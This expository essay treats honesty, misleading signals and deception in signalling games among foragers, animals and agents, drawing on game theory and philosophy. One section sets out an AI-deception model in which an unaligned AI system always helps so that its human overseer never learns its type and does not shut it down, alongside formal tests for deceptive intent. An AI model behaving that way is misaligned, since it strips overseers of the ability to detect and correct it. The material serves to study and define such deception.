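# Modelling the honesty of cooperating agents: when a signal can be treated as a truthful report

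## Senders, receivers and beliefs

In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers, which may be animals, people, robots or programs, act in the same surroundings, and what each one achieves depends partly on what the others do. They rarely all see the same things, so they often act on signals from one another, such as a call, a light or a line of text. This is risky because the sender may have misjudged what it saw or may gain from misleading the others. Game theorists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied when an agent may take such a signal as a truthful report. They use much the same tools, including a formal description of who sees what and who gains from what, and a rule for updating beliefs when a signal arrives.

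In a simple example, two foragers look for food that is equally likely to be at the end of the left path or the right path. One has looked down both paths from a ridge but cannot get to the food from there. The other stands at the fork and cannot see the end of either path. The forager on the ridge can give a high call or a low call, and the forager at the fork hears it and picks a path. The forager on the ridge is the *sender*, the agent that produces a signal, and the forager at the fork is the *receiver*, the agent that may change its beliefs or actions because of that signal.

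### The foragers' game

In game theory, a *game* is any situation in which the result for each agent depends on the choices of several agents. To write one down, a modeller lists the agents, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, and the *payoffs*, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each agent. The foragers' game has two states (food on the left or food on the right), two calls for the sender and two paths for the receiver. Both foragers get a payoff of 1 if the receiver walks to the food and 0 otherwise.

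The receiver cannot see the food, and the sender does not know how the receiver will interpret the call. Garrido-Merchán's monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats such cases as partially observable stochastic games, in which each agent gets its own private observations and must choose using only those. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview of that field, expresses the policy as a probability for each action given the agent's own history of observations and past actions. For example, the receiver's policy might be "go left after a high call, right after a low one".

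A lone agent that faces a hidden state can summarize its whole history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each state of the world. With two agents, as Garrido-Merchán points out, a belief about the world is not enough. What happens next depends partly on what the other agent does, which depends on what that agent has seen and what it believes about the first. The receiver at the fork is therefore uncertain about the food and about the forager on the ridge, and a single call is evidence about both.

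Games also differ in how far the agents' interests coincide. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) sets out the usual division. In a *fully cooperative* game all agents receive the same payoff, in an adversarial game one side's gain is the other's loss, and in a *mixed-motive* game the agents' interests overlap only in part. Foragers that put all their food in a common store and eat equal shares play a fully cooperative game. If each instead eats what it reaches first, but they need each other to watch for predators, the game is mixed-motive, because the sender wants its companion to survive but also wants the larger meal.

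A signal is not always worth acting on, even when agents share payoffs. Garrido-Merchán works through a case in which two rescuers must each enter one of two doors, with a victim behind one of them. Each gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. Together they score 10 if both pick the right door, lose 10 if both pick the wrong one, and incur a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of 2, following the signals scores 5.36 on average, against 0 for ignoring them. With a penalty of 20, the average for following them falls to −0.4, so the rescuers do better to agree on a fixed door beforehand and ignore their signals, even though the signals are just as accurate. What an agent should believe and what it should do are therefore separate problems, and a sender's honesty bears directly only on what to believe.

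### Signals, cues and messages

The receiver may learn something from the sender without any call. If the sender's footprints turn left, the receiver can infer that it went left, though the sender did not leave them to inform anyone. Biologists call this kind of evidence a *cue*. Stegmann (2013), in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*, illustrates the difference between cues and signals with rattlesnakes. The rattle probably evolved to warn off predators, which makes it a signal. But its click rate also rises with the snake's body temperature, and ground squirrels become more vigilant when they hear a warm snake, which is more agile and so more dangerous. The click rate did not evolve to tell squirrels about temperature, so it is a cue, carried by the same sound as the signal.

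Biologists disagree about how to define a signal. Stegmann compares two well-known definitions. Daniel Otte (1974) defines a signal as a trait that natural selection has shaped or maintained because it conveys information. John Maynard Smith and David Harper (2003) define it without reference to information, as something that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, uses a close variant to distinguish signals from cues, where only the receiver has adapted, and from coercion, such as a push, where only the actor has. Artificial agents have no evolutionary history, so a definition that covers them has to be wider. Here a *signal* is anything one agent does or leaves behind that carries information to another and that is produced,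 evolved or learned partly for that effect. An ant's pheromone trail is a signal in this sense, even though the ant has left by the time another ant detects the trail.

A cue can evolve into a signal. A dog has to uncover its teeth before it bites, so a rival that saw bared teeth could once expect a bite and flee. Smit explains that selection then acted on both sender and receiver until teeth-baring became a separate threat display. This matters to the receiver because a dog can now bare its teeth to be seen, without biting.

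The foragers' call is a *message*, an explicit signal sent through a channel kept for communication, usually by an identifiable sender. The receiver knows who called and that the call was meant for it, but may not know who left an old trail on the ground or whether the trail was meant for it.

### How a call gets its meaning

Nothing about a high call suggests "left", but in 1969 the philosopher David Lewis used a game to show how such a signal can come to mean something. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) describes the game, which has the same structure as the foragers'. Chance picks a state, the sender sees the state and chooses a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players are rewarded when the receiver picks it. The smallest version has two states, two signals and two acts.

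A *code* is the rule that links states of the world, or the sender's beliefs about them, to signals. The foragers have two codes that tell the states apart, and each works perfectly if the receiver reads it the same way:

| | Food left | Food right | Receiver's matching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | high call | low call | high: go left; low: go right |
| Code B | low call | high call | low: go left; high: go right |

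Lewis called each matched pair of sender's and receiver's rules a *signalling system*. Swapping the two calls in both rules turns one system into the other without changing any payoff, so there is no reason in the game itself to prefer code A to code B. The meaning of the high call is therefore a convention between the two foragers.

When a sender with code A is paired with a receiver with code B, the receiver walks the wrong way every time, although the call still distinguishes the two states perfectly. Garrido-Merchán gives a similar case for trained agents. The agents in each of two separate training runs can learn a convention that earns them a perfect score, but one agent from each run, paired together, can score zero.

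Two foragers can arrive at a shared code without agreeing on it first through *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number as a reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that were rewarded. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, presents the process with urns. The sender has one urn for "food left" and one for "food right", each with a ball for the high call and a ball for the low call. The receiver has an urn for each call, with a ball for each path. Suppose the food is on the left. The sender draws "high" from its "food left" urn, and the receiver draws "go left" from its "high" urn. The walk succeeds, so each forager returns its ball and adds another of the same kind to the same urn. The chance of a high call when the food is on the left rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as does the chance of going left after a high call. After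 a failure, the urns stay as they were. Each extra ball changes the proportions less than the one before, so learning slows as balls accumulate.

Larger learning agents use a neural network's adjustable parameters instead of urns, but the principle is the same. In the two-state game with even odds, the urn process ends in a signalling system with probability 1, a result that Skyrms (2008) cites in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*. Which of the two systems it reaches depends on chance in the early draws.

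Success is less certain when the odds are uneven. If the food is nearly always on the right, the receiver does well by going right whatever it hears, so the sender gains nothing by matching its calls to the food. Game theorists call this a *pooling equilibrium*. The sender ignores the state, the receiver ignores the signal, and neither can do better by changing alone. Skyrms notes that in evolutionary versions of the game with uneven odds, some populations settle into this equilibrium and never develop a working signal.

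A high call cannot be false until the foragers have settled on a code, because it has no fixed meaning yet. Once both foragers use code A, the high call means "left". It is then a *report*, a signal that can be true or false because its content is fixed for both sides. Many models start with a code already settled. *Reasoning in Reference Games*, for example, describes games in which each message has a conventional meaning, the set of states in which it is true, and both players know that meaning.

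### What to believe when the call comes

Suppose, then, that code A is settled and the receiver hears "left". How sure should it be that the food is on the left? Bayes' rule gives the answer. It starts from the receiver's prior probability for each state and weighs it by how often the signal occurs in that state:

P(food left | "left") = P("left" | food left) × P(food left) ÷ [P("left" | food left) × P(food left) + P("left" | food right) × P(food right)]

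Stegmann applies the rule to red deer. A stag starts by thinking a rival is equally likely to be weak or strong. Strong stags roar frequently 80% of the time and weak ones 5% of the time. When the rival roars frequently, the probability the stag assigns to its being weak drops from 0.5 to 0.06. The stag needs those percentages to update its belief. If it knew nothing about how roaring relates to strength, the roar would carry no information for it.

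For the forager at the fork, two probabilities determine how the sender's calls relate to the location of the food. Let *a* be the sender's accuracy, the probability that it saw the correct side. Let *h* be the receiver's *honesty estimate*, the probability it assigns to the sender being honest about the matter at hand, meaning that the call matches what the sender believes. Assume for now that a dishonest sender always calls the opposite of what it saw, and that neither *a* nor *h* depends on where the food is.

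If the food is on the left, the receiver hears "left" in two cases. An honest sender saw correctly, with probability *ha*, or a dishonest sender saw wrongly and reversed its own mistake, with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*). If the food is on the right, "left" comes from an honest mistake or an effective lie, with probability *h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a*. These two totals add up to 1, so with even prior odds the long fraction shrinks to

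P(food left | "left") = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

Suppose the sender's accuracy is 0.9, which matches the 10% error that Skyrms gives the senders in one of his models. With an honesty estimate of 0.8, the probability that "left" is correct is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. With an honesty estimate of 0.5, it is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. This is what the receiver believed before the signal, so the signal is worthless, whatever the sender's accuracy. Treating the signal as a truthful report means fixing *h* at 1, which allows for honest mistakes but not for lies. The second term then vanishes, and the probability is *a*, or 0.9.

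The table gives these values and those for a receiver that had reason to expect the food on the right and began with a probability of 0.2 that it was on the left.

| Honesty estimate *h* | Belief in "left", prior 0.5 | Belief in "left", prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With even odds, a receiver that wrongly sets *h* at 1 instead of 0.8 is overconfident but still takes the better path. With a prior of 0.2, the same error changes the decision. The receiver goes left because it puts the probability that left is better at 0.69, when the correct figure is 0.42 and it should go right. The chance of a lie also removes more information than the drop from 0.90 to 0.74 suggests. Freeborn measures the information in a signal by how far it moves the receiver's probabilities from the prior, in bits. With even odds, the call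 carries about 0.53 bits if the sender is known to be honest and about 0.17 bits at *h* = 0.8, so a one-in-five chance of a lie removes roughly two-thirds of the information.

The sender in the bottom row always lies, but it is as informative as one that never lies, because the receiver can reverse every call. It also makes exactly the same calls as an honest sender that uses code B, so the receiver cannot tell the two apart from the calls and the food alone. Honesty and accuracy are also hard to separate, because they enter the formula in the same way. A sender with *h* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.8 also yields 0.74, so a receiver that finds the calls right 74% of the time cannot tell from that figure whether to doubt the sender's accuracy or its honesty.

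The formula depends heavily on the assumption that dishonest senders reverse what they saw. Suppose instead that a dishonest sender calls "left" whatever it saw, perhaps to keep the right-hand path for itself. With *h* = 0.8, *a* = 0.9 and even odds, a call of "left" is now correct with probability 0.77. Only an honest sender calls "right", so that call is correct with the full probability of 0.9. The receiver can therefore trust the same sender fully when it calls "right" but less when it calls "left", and it needs some idea of what a dishonest sender would want it to believe.

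All these calculations take *h* as given. Setting *h* to 1 is convenient because the receiver can then ignore the sender's aims and consider only the code and how well the sender sees. But the receiver can't derive that value from the call or from Bayes' rule, so assuming that *h* is near 1 needs a separate justification.

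## Accurate, honest, misleading and deceptive signals

As the foragers' calls showed, a signal's truth and its sender's honesty are separate matters. A signal is *accurate* if its content matches the world, whatever the sender believed. It is *honest* if its content, under the code in use, matches what the sender believes, and a truthful report is one that is honest in this sense. A signal is *misleading* if it moves the receiver's belief away from the truth, for whatever reason. A misleading signal is *deceptive* if the sender sends it because it misleads, or if evolution or learning has favoured it for that reason.

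### Cases that separate the terms

Suppose the forager on the ridge mistakes a pale rock on the left for food and calls "left". The call is honest but inaccurate, and it misleads the receiver without being deceptive.

A lie can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, believes that his comrade Gris is hiding with his cousins. He tells his interrogators that Gris is in the cemetery, and Gris happens to be there. Ibbieta lied, but his statement was accurate and gave the interrogators a true belief about where Gris was. They were wrong only about what Ibbieta believed, so calling a signal misleading requires specifying what it is misleading about.

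In another of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Her statement is honest, but it misleads John because he assumes that she has answered his question. A sender with a richer code than the foragers' two calls can mislead in this way by choosing which truths to tell, but the foragers cannot.

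Silence has no content unless a code gives it one. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror's silence in response to questions counted as a negative answer and led to his conviction for perjury. Silence can also mislead without a code. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* reproduces a passage in which Ellin counts deliberately withholding information as deception if it leads the other person to a false conclusion.

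The last two cases are both lies. In the first, Sophie tells Nicole that she has no homework, but Nicole does not believe her and so is not misled. This is still a lie by the encyclopedia's definition, because a lie does not have to succeed. In the second, the forager on the ridge sees food on the right with a snake beside it. The foragers have no call for danger, so it calls "left" to keep its companion away. The companion now has a false belief about the food but is better off. Even a sender with the same payoffs as the receiver could have a reason to do this.

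| Case | Accurate | Honest | Misleading | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lie that happens to be true | yes | no | no | no |
| True but selective statement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Silence with no agreed meaning, from which the receiver infers nothing | no content | no content | no | no |
| Silence that falsely stands for "nothing to report" | no | no | yes | yes |
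| False statement that nobody believes | no | no | no | no |
| False signal that helps its receiver | no | no | yes | yes |

Mary's answer passes the test for honesty but is still deceptive. A receiver that correctly sets *h* to 1 therefore avoids being deceived only if it believes what the code conveys and infers nothing more from the sender's choice of words.

### Functional accounts: what the signal does and who gains

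*Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Lewis, states the traditional philosophical definition that you deceive someone if and only if you intentionally cause them to have a false belief. Requiring intention excludes accidents, as a definition of deception must, but it also excludes many animals. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach, presumably without any intentions about what the males believe. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, describe a dilemma for intentional accounts, in which requiring intention leaves out the firefly but dropping the requirement leaves no way to distinguish deception from error.

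Functional accounts put the signal's effects in place of the intention. If a sender gains by misleading others, natural selection or reward keeps the signal in use, so it is no accident that receivers are misled. The best-known formal version comes from Brian Skyrms's 2010 book on signals. He measures the information that a signal *M* carries in favour of a state *S* as

log₂ [P(*S* | *M*) ÷ P(*S*)]

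The information a signal carries about a state is positive if the signal raises the state's probability and negative if it lowers it. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. It is deceptive if the sender systematically sends such misinformation in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. As Fallis and Lewis explain, Skyrms measures the sender's gain and the receiver's loss against what each would get if the receiver knew the state.

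Skyrms illustrates this with a game, and Fallis and Lewis supply a story for it. In their story, the females of a species are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, with equal probability. A female signals to a male, who then chooses where to mate. The first number in each cell is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

| Female's type | On land | In water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
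| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. After the shared signal, the male assigns each of those two types a probability of 1/2. He would get 8 at the beach and an average of 5 on land or in water, so he goes to the beach. When the female is amphibious, her signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's definition, she has deceived him. The arrangement is stable because neither side can do better by changing alone. Skyrms used a game of this kind to argue, against Immanuel Kant, that universal deception is possible.

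Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that the shared signal means "terrestrial or amphibious", which is true, so the female has only said less than she knows. Fallis and Lewis support this with the example of a ball hidden under one of three cups. If you lift the third cup and find nothing, your probabilities go from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, as the male's do, and nobody would say that the empty cup misled you. They conclude that a signal misleads only if it makes the whole set of probabilities less accurate. One measure of inaccuracy that Godfrey-Smith describes is −log₂ of the probability given to the actual state. For the male this falls from 1.58 bits to 1 bit, so the signal has made his probabilities more accurate.

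A small change to the females' strategy produces a signal that does mislead. Suppose terrestrial females send signal 1 with probability 7/9 and signal 2 otherwise, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females send signal 3. When an amphibious female sends signal 1, the probability of her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9. The male still goes to the beach, and the arrangement is still stable. Fallis and Lewis call this deception. But he would also have gone to the beach after signal 2, so she gains nothing by misleading him here. The females gain from the mixture as a whole, because it keeps the male from being sure enough of either type to choose land or water.

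Skyrms's test for the sender's gain also gives both false positives and false negatives. Fallis and Lewis describe a second game in which an amphibious female gets 4 by signalling that she is terrestrial. She meets Skyrms's test because she would get 0 if the male knew her type, but she would get 12 from a signal that told him nothing. Selection does not maintain the misleading signal, which may be just a mistake. In a third game, the females have only two signals for the three types. An amphibious female gets 2 if she uses the same signal as aquatic females and 5 if she uses the terrestrial signal, so selection favours the false signal. She fails Skyrms's test because she would get 10 if the male knew her type.

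Accounts of deception also disagree about whether the receiver has to lose. Fallis and Lewis drop this requirement because it excludes lies told for the receiver's good, like a call that keeps a forager away from a snake, and because the receiver's loss doesn't explain why the sender keeps sending the signal. Artiga and Paternotte also drop the requirement that the sender gain. On their account, deception requires only that the function of a trait or behaviour is to misinform. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the same test to people, which implies that they can deceive without intending to.

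Godfrey-Smith instead distinguishes uses of a signal that help to keep receivers responding to it from uses that would undermine that response if they became more common. He calls the second kind deceptive, and his examples include the fireflies and a male vervet monkey that gives false alarm calls to keep a rival away. Martínez replies in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015) with games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining communication.

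In the firefly example, whether the predator's flash counts as misleading depends on whose probabilities the modeller uses. Fallis and Lewis assume that the receiver responds as if it knew the sender's strategy. For a male that has adapted to the mimicry, a flash rules out only the possibility that neither kind of female is near, and it raises the probability of both kinds in proportion. They accept the odd consequence that the predator's flash was deceptive when the mimicry began but no longer is. However, a male that takes every flash as coming from a *Photinus* female is still misled each time the predator flashes. A receiver that treats signals as truthful reports is in the same position, so whether a signal misleads it depends on the receiver's honesty estimate as well as on the sender.

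Even a signal that misleads by these stricter measures need not be exploitative. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, treats the first mating game as the problem of designing one code for two users with different needs. The arrangement that suits the females best gives them an average payoff of 10 and the males 8.67, while the one that suits the males best gives them 10 and the females 4.67. Martínez constructs a code with payoffs exactly halfway between these, 7.33 for the females and 9.33 for the males. Two of its three signals are deceptive by Skyrms's test, and one of those two lowers the probability of the true type from 0.33 to 0.3. This compromise is not an equilibrium, so the two sides would need some other reason to keep to it. But it shows that a receiver can't judge from individual signals whether a sender is exploiting it.

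### The causal-game definition

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, give a functional definition that does not mention beliefs. They draw a game as a diagram whose arrows show what affects what and what each agent observes before it acts. In their main example, the sender is an AI system and the receiver is a human who can switch it off. The system is aligned with the human's preferences (*V* = 1) or not (*V* = −1), with equal probability, and only the system knows which. It either helps people (*D*ₛ = 1) or does not (*D*ₛ = −1). The human sees this and either leaves it running (*D*ₜ = 1) or shuts it down (*D*ₜ = −1). The payoffs are

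system: *V* × *D*ₛ + 10 × *D*ₜ  human: *V* × *D*ₜ

An unaligned system gets utility from not helping, but ten times as much from staying on. In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues study, the system always helps because the human would otherwise shut it down, so no shutdown occurs. Ward and colleagues then build up their definition of deception in three steps.

1. The sender has an incentive to *influence* the receiver's decision if there is some worse policy it could have followed that would have changed the decision, once the receiver had responded to that policy as well as it could. Here the system could have helped only when aligned. The human would then have shut down the unaligned systems, so the incentive exists.
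2. The sender has an incentive to *signal* *V* if it has an incentive to influence the decision in the actual game but none in an altered game where the receiver observes *V*. A human who observed *V* would shut down exactly the unaligned systems, whatever they did. The system's influence therefore comes entirely from the human's ignorance of *V*.
3. The sender has an incentive to *deceive* the receiver about *V* if it has an incentive to signal *V* and the receiver's decision differs from the one it would make if it observed *V* while the sender's policy stayed the same. The human leaves every system running but would shut down half of them if it knew their types, so the system has this incentive.

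It follows that an agent cannot be deceived about a variable it observes. If the receiver observes *V* exactly before each of its decisions, the altered game in step 2 is the same as the actual game. To deceive the receiver about *V*, the sender would need to both have and lack an incentive to influence the decision in the same game, which is impossible. A noisy observation of *V* is a different variable, so a sender may still deceive a receiver about *V* if the receiver has only a noisy observation of it.

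Ward and colleagues' definition of deception covers more than misleading signals. In the shutdown game every system helps, aligned or not, so the help carries no information, and the human's probability that the system is aligned stays at 1/2. Fallis and Lewis would say that the system keeps the human in the dark. Fallis notes in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) that the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted this as deception in a wider sense. Ward and colleagues also include a system that is rewarded only for accurate predictions and so reports a diamond's location in coordinates too precise for a human to follow. In another of their examples, a system blocks an intelligence report that it has not read, to avoid a missile launch. It has no belief about the report's contents, so it can't be misreporting one.

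Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they based this definition on truthfulness, which for them means signalling the facts, rather than honesty, which means signalling one's beliefs. They point out that honesty gives a weaker guarantee, because a system could manipulate its own beliefs and then report them honestly.

### Intentional accounts: what the sender believes and aims at

The traditional definition of lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The term *honest* concerns the second condition. The definition doesn't require the statement to be false or the hearer to accept it, so Ibbieta and Sophie both lied. Deceiving someone, by contrast, requires that they end up with a false belief.

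Applied literally, these conditions require a mind on the sender's side. Ward's later paper with Tom Everitt and others, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, brings belief and intention into causal games by defining both through behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definitions. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false. Roughly, it intends to cause an outcome if it would have been content with some alternative policy had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. A sender then deceives a receiver about a proposition if three things hold:

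- the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision;
- the receiver believes the proposition and it is false;
- the sender does not believe it.

Sahbane and colleagues analyse a game in which the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The sender chooses to defend or retreat, and the receiver, which does not know the sender's strength, then decides whether to attack. The receiver wants to attack only a weak sender. The sender gets 2 if it avoids an attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium, the sender always defends, and the receiver attacks only if it sees a retreat.

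When the sender is weak, the receiver does not attack, just as if it had observed that the sender was strong. It would have attacked if it had observed weakness, so by the behavioural test it falsely believes that the sender is strong. If the receiver were certain never to attack, the sender would prefer the honest policy of retreating when weak, so the sender intends to prevent the attack. The sender also does not believe that it is strong, so all three conditions hold.

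The later definition applies to what happens in a particular state of the world, whereas the 2022 definition describes an incentive at an equilibrium. The later definition excludes sincere mistakes, because a mistaken sender believes what it conveys. It also excludes the system with the incomprehensible coordinates, which would report them whatever the human decided and so does not intend to cause the decision. A sender with no opinion can still deceive, since the third condition requires only that it lacks the belief. The definition is still wider than the everyday idea of deception as causing a false belief. In this game, the receiver gives strength a probability of 0.9 both before and after the sender acts, so the sender exploits a false belief without creating or strengthening it.

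### A simple learner and a planner

We can test the two families on a sender made of Freeborn's urns. Suppose the forager on the ridge can now reach the food and eats whatever its companion misses, while the companion has learned code A from honest senders. When the food is on the left and the ridge forager draws "low", the companion goes right and the ridge forager eats, so its "food left" urn gains a "low" ball. As long as the companion keeps following code A, more such rounds will make nearly every call false.

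On a functional account, this is deception. The calls mislead, and the sender has learned them because they mislead. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* shows that such a verdict requires only the sender's rewards and the logarithm of the probability that the receiver assigns to the true state. On the traditional intentional account, the urns cannot deceive because they have no beliefs or aims.

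The answer is less obvious under the behavioural definitions. The urn sender passes the test for belief because it calls differently depending on where it sees the food. It also passes the test for intention, because honest calls would earn the same reward if the companion were bound to take the wrong path anyway. This holds only while the urns are still learning. Sahbane and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and urns whose contents no longer change would not adapt. The training process that filled them would have adapted, so any intention would belong to that process.

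A planning sender uses a model of its companion to predict which path each call will lead to, then makes the call with the best result for itself. If it calls "right" to send the companion away from food on the left, and the companion goes right, the call is deceptive under intentional accounts, even the first time. That particular call has no history of selection or reward, so a functional account that relies on such history has to appeal to the function of the planning that produced it. Functional accounts work better when training has rewarded a sender for selective truths and the sender has no plan to mislead anyone. The table's definition of *deceptive* allows either kind of account, so it covers both senders.

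### What a receiver needs to know

A receiver needs to know both the code and what the sender believed to call a signal dishonest. For example, it can call the signal dishonest if it knows that the sender clearly saw food on the left and called "right" under code A. A receiver that knows only that the call was wrong cannot rule out an honest mistake.

A receiver can judge a signal functionally deceptive without access to the sender's mind, but needs a lot of information about the sender's behaviour. One false call, or even a run of them, is not enough. The receiver has to know the actual state, at least afterwards, and how often the sender uses each signal in each state, because a signal misleads only as part of a whole strategy. The receiver also needs evidence that the signal stays in use because it misleads. Payoffs can provide some of this evidence, but Skyrms's comparison with a fully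 informed receiver is an unreliable guide.

A receiver can judge a single call by the sender's intent, but only if it knows what the sender believed at the time and what the sender would have done if the receiver's action had been certain in advance. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks intent by going through every state of a small game, using both agents' policies and an honest policy for comparison. A designer may have all of this information, but an agent in the middle of a shared task usually has neither its partner's policy nor a long record of its partner's calls. It may still know what its partner stands to gain, and can use this to work out whether a false report would be worth sending.

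## Whether cooperation makes signals honest

If the two foragers put all their food in a common store and eat equal shares, a lie that sends the receiver down the wrong path costs the liar its own meal as well. This is the usual reason for trusting a cooperating partner. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The sender and the receiver get the same payoff.
2. The sender's policy serves that payoff.
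3. A better-informed receiver never lowers the payoff.
4. The sender's information is good.
5. Both agents use the same code.

The first three conditions give the sender a reason to report what it believes, so they support an honesty estimate near 1. Good information makes an honest report likely to be accurate, and a common code lets the receiver read it. If all five conditions hold, the receiver can treat the signal as a truthful report and act on it.

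### Objections to the premises

Cooperating agents can signal honestly without having equal payoffs. A receiver usually knows that it shares a task with the sender, but a shared task does not guarantee equal payoffs. One forager may have young to feed and care more about the size of the meal. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides on costless communication, that full honesty can be an equilibrium whenever both agents rank the receiver's actions in the same order in every state. One forager can get three times as much from each meal as the other, as long as both want the receiver to walk to the food. In an interview for Web of Stories, John Maynard Smith similarly said of his own signalling model that a costless signal can be reliable if one animal benefits from asking for help exactly when the other benefits from giving it.

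Even when the sender and receiver have equal payoffs, the sender's policy may not maximize them. The foragers may be stuck in a pooling equilibrium, or *babbling equilibrium*, where the calls carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Every game in which sending a message doesn't itself change the payoffs has such an equilibrium.

However, learning agents tend to move away from babbling. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study a sender that observes a number between 0 and 1 and a receiver that tries to match it, with equal payoffs. For each number, the sender keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message and favours the messages with the highest estimates. Suppose the sender babbles, but by chance sends one message slightly more often when the number is high. The receiver responds to that message with a slightly higher action. This raises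 the payoff when the number is high, so the sender uses the message even more for high numbers.

With 21 possible numbers, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations that started from babbling and 1,000 that started from full revelation. The agents achieved between 98.0% and 99.5% of the possible gain from communication in the first set, and between 98.5% and 99.7% in the second. No run ended with full revelation. These results depend on a receiver that knows the sender's current policy, or at least learns it faster than the sender changes it. Similar results aren't guaranteed when both agents learn slowly. Calvano and colleagues cite Pawlowitsch (2008), in which evolving populations get stuck with a poor code even though their interests coincide.

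An honest sender can still be badly informed, and equal payoffs don't make its observations more accurate. A receiver that overestimates the sender's accuracy can take the wrong path, just as it can by overestimating the sender's honesty. A receiver that knows the true accuracy can allow for it. With a richer code, an honest sender could also report how sure it is. Neither remedy works if the sender overestimates its own accuracy and the receiver doesn't know the true accuracy either.

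Whether two agents share a code depends on their history. Codes A and B serve the foragers equally well, so the receiver cannot infer from a shared payoff which one a stranger uses. Assuming a common code is safer when the partners learned together, because a mismatch would have lowered both their payoffs and given them a reason to correct it. It is also safer when one designer gave both agents the code.

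The claim that a better-informed receiver never lowers the payoff is a theorem under certain conditions. The receiver must know how signals relate to states and must always take the action with the highest expected payoff. If *u* is the shared payoff, *m* a signal and *a* an action, then

Σₘ P(*m*) × maxₐ E[*u* | *a*, *m*] ≥ maxₐ E[*u* | *a*]

The left side is the receiver's average payoff when it uses the signal, and the right side is the best average payoff it can get without the signal. The left side can't be smaller, because the receiver could always ignore the signal. But the theorem is about averages, so a true signal can still lower the payoff in a single case. For example, an honest call would have sent the forager to food with a snake beside it. Losses are more regular when the receiver gives reports the wrong weight.

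### A false report that helps both agents

Suppose the left path leads to 6 units of food and the right path to 4, and both foragers get a payoff equal to the amount the receiver finds. The receiver can see the food on the right but knows about the left only from the sender, whose reports it halves because it suspects exaggeration. If the sender truthfully reports 6, the receiver believes 3 and goes right, and both get 4. If the sender reports 12, the receiver believes 6 and goes left, and both get 6.

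The report of 12 is false and dishonest under the code, but it gives the receiver an accurate belief, while the honest report misleads it. The shared payoff alone therefore gives the sender a reason to lie. The sender does not need to know what is on the right, because doubling every report cancels the halving.

Once one forager always doubles the number, the other always halves it, and both rely on this habit, they have in effect changed their code so that "12" means 6. The sender is then honest under the code in use. This reasoning does not cover the first doubled report, or a third forager that overhears the call and takes it literally. The new arrangement also breaks down if only one side gives it up, as the last row of the table shows.

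| Left holds | Report | What the receiver does with it | Belief about the left | Path | Both get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | halves it | 3 | right | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | halves it | 6 | left | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | halves it | 3 | right | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | believes it | 6 | left | 3 |

A receiver that starts to trust a doubling sender fully thus does worse than one that keeps discounting its reports. To choose well, the receiver must consider how the sender expects it to respond. But if the receiver had taken reports at face value from the start, a sender with the same payoff would have had no reason to inflate them. So when payoffs are equal, the receiver's trust or suspicion can help determine whether the sender reports honestly.

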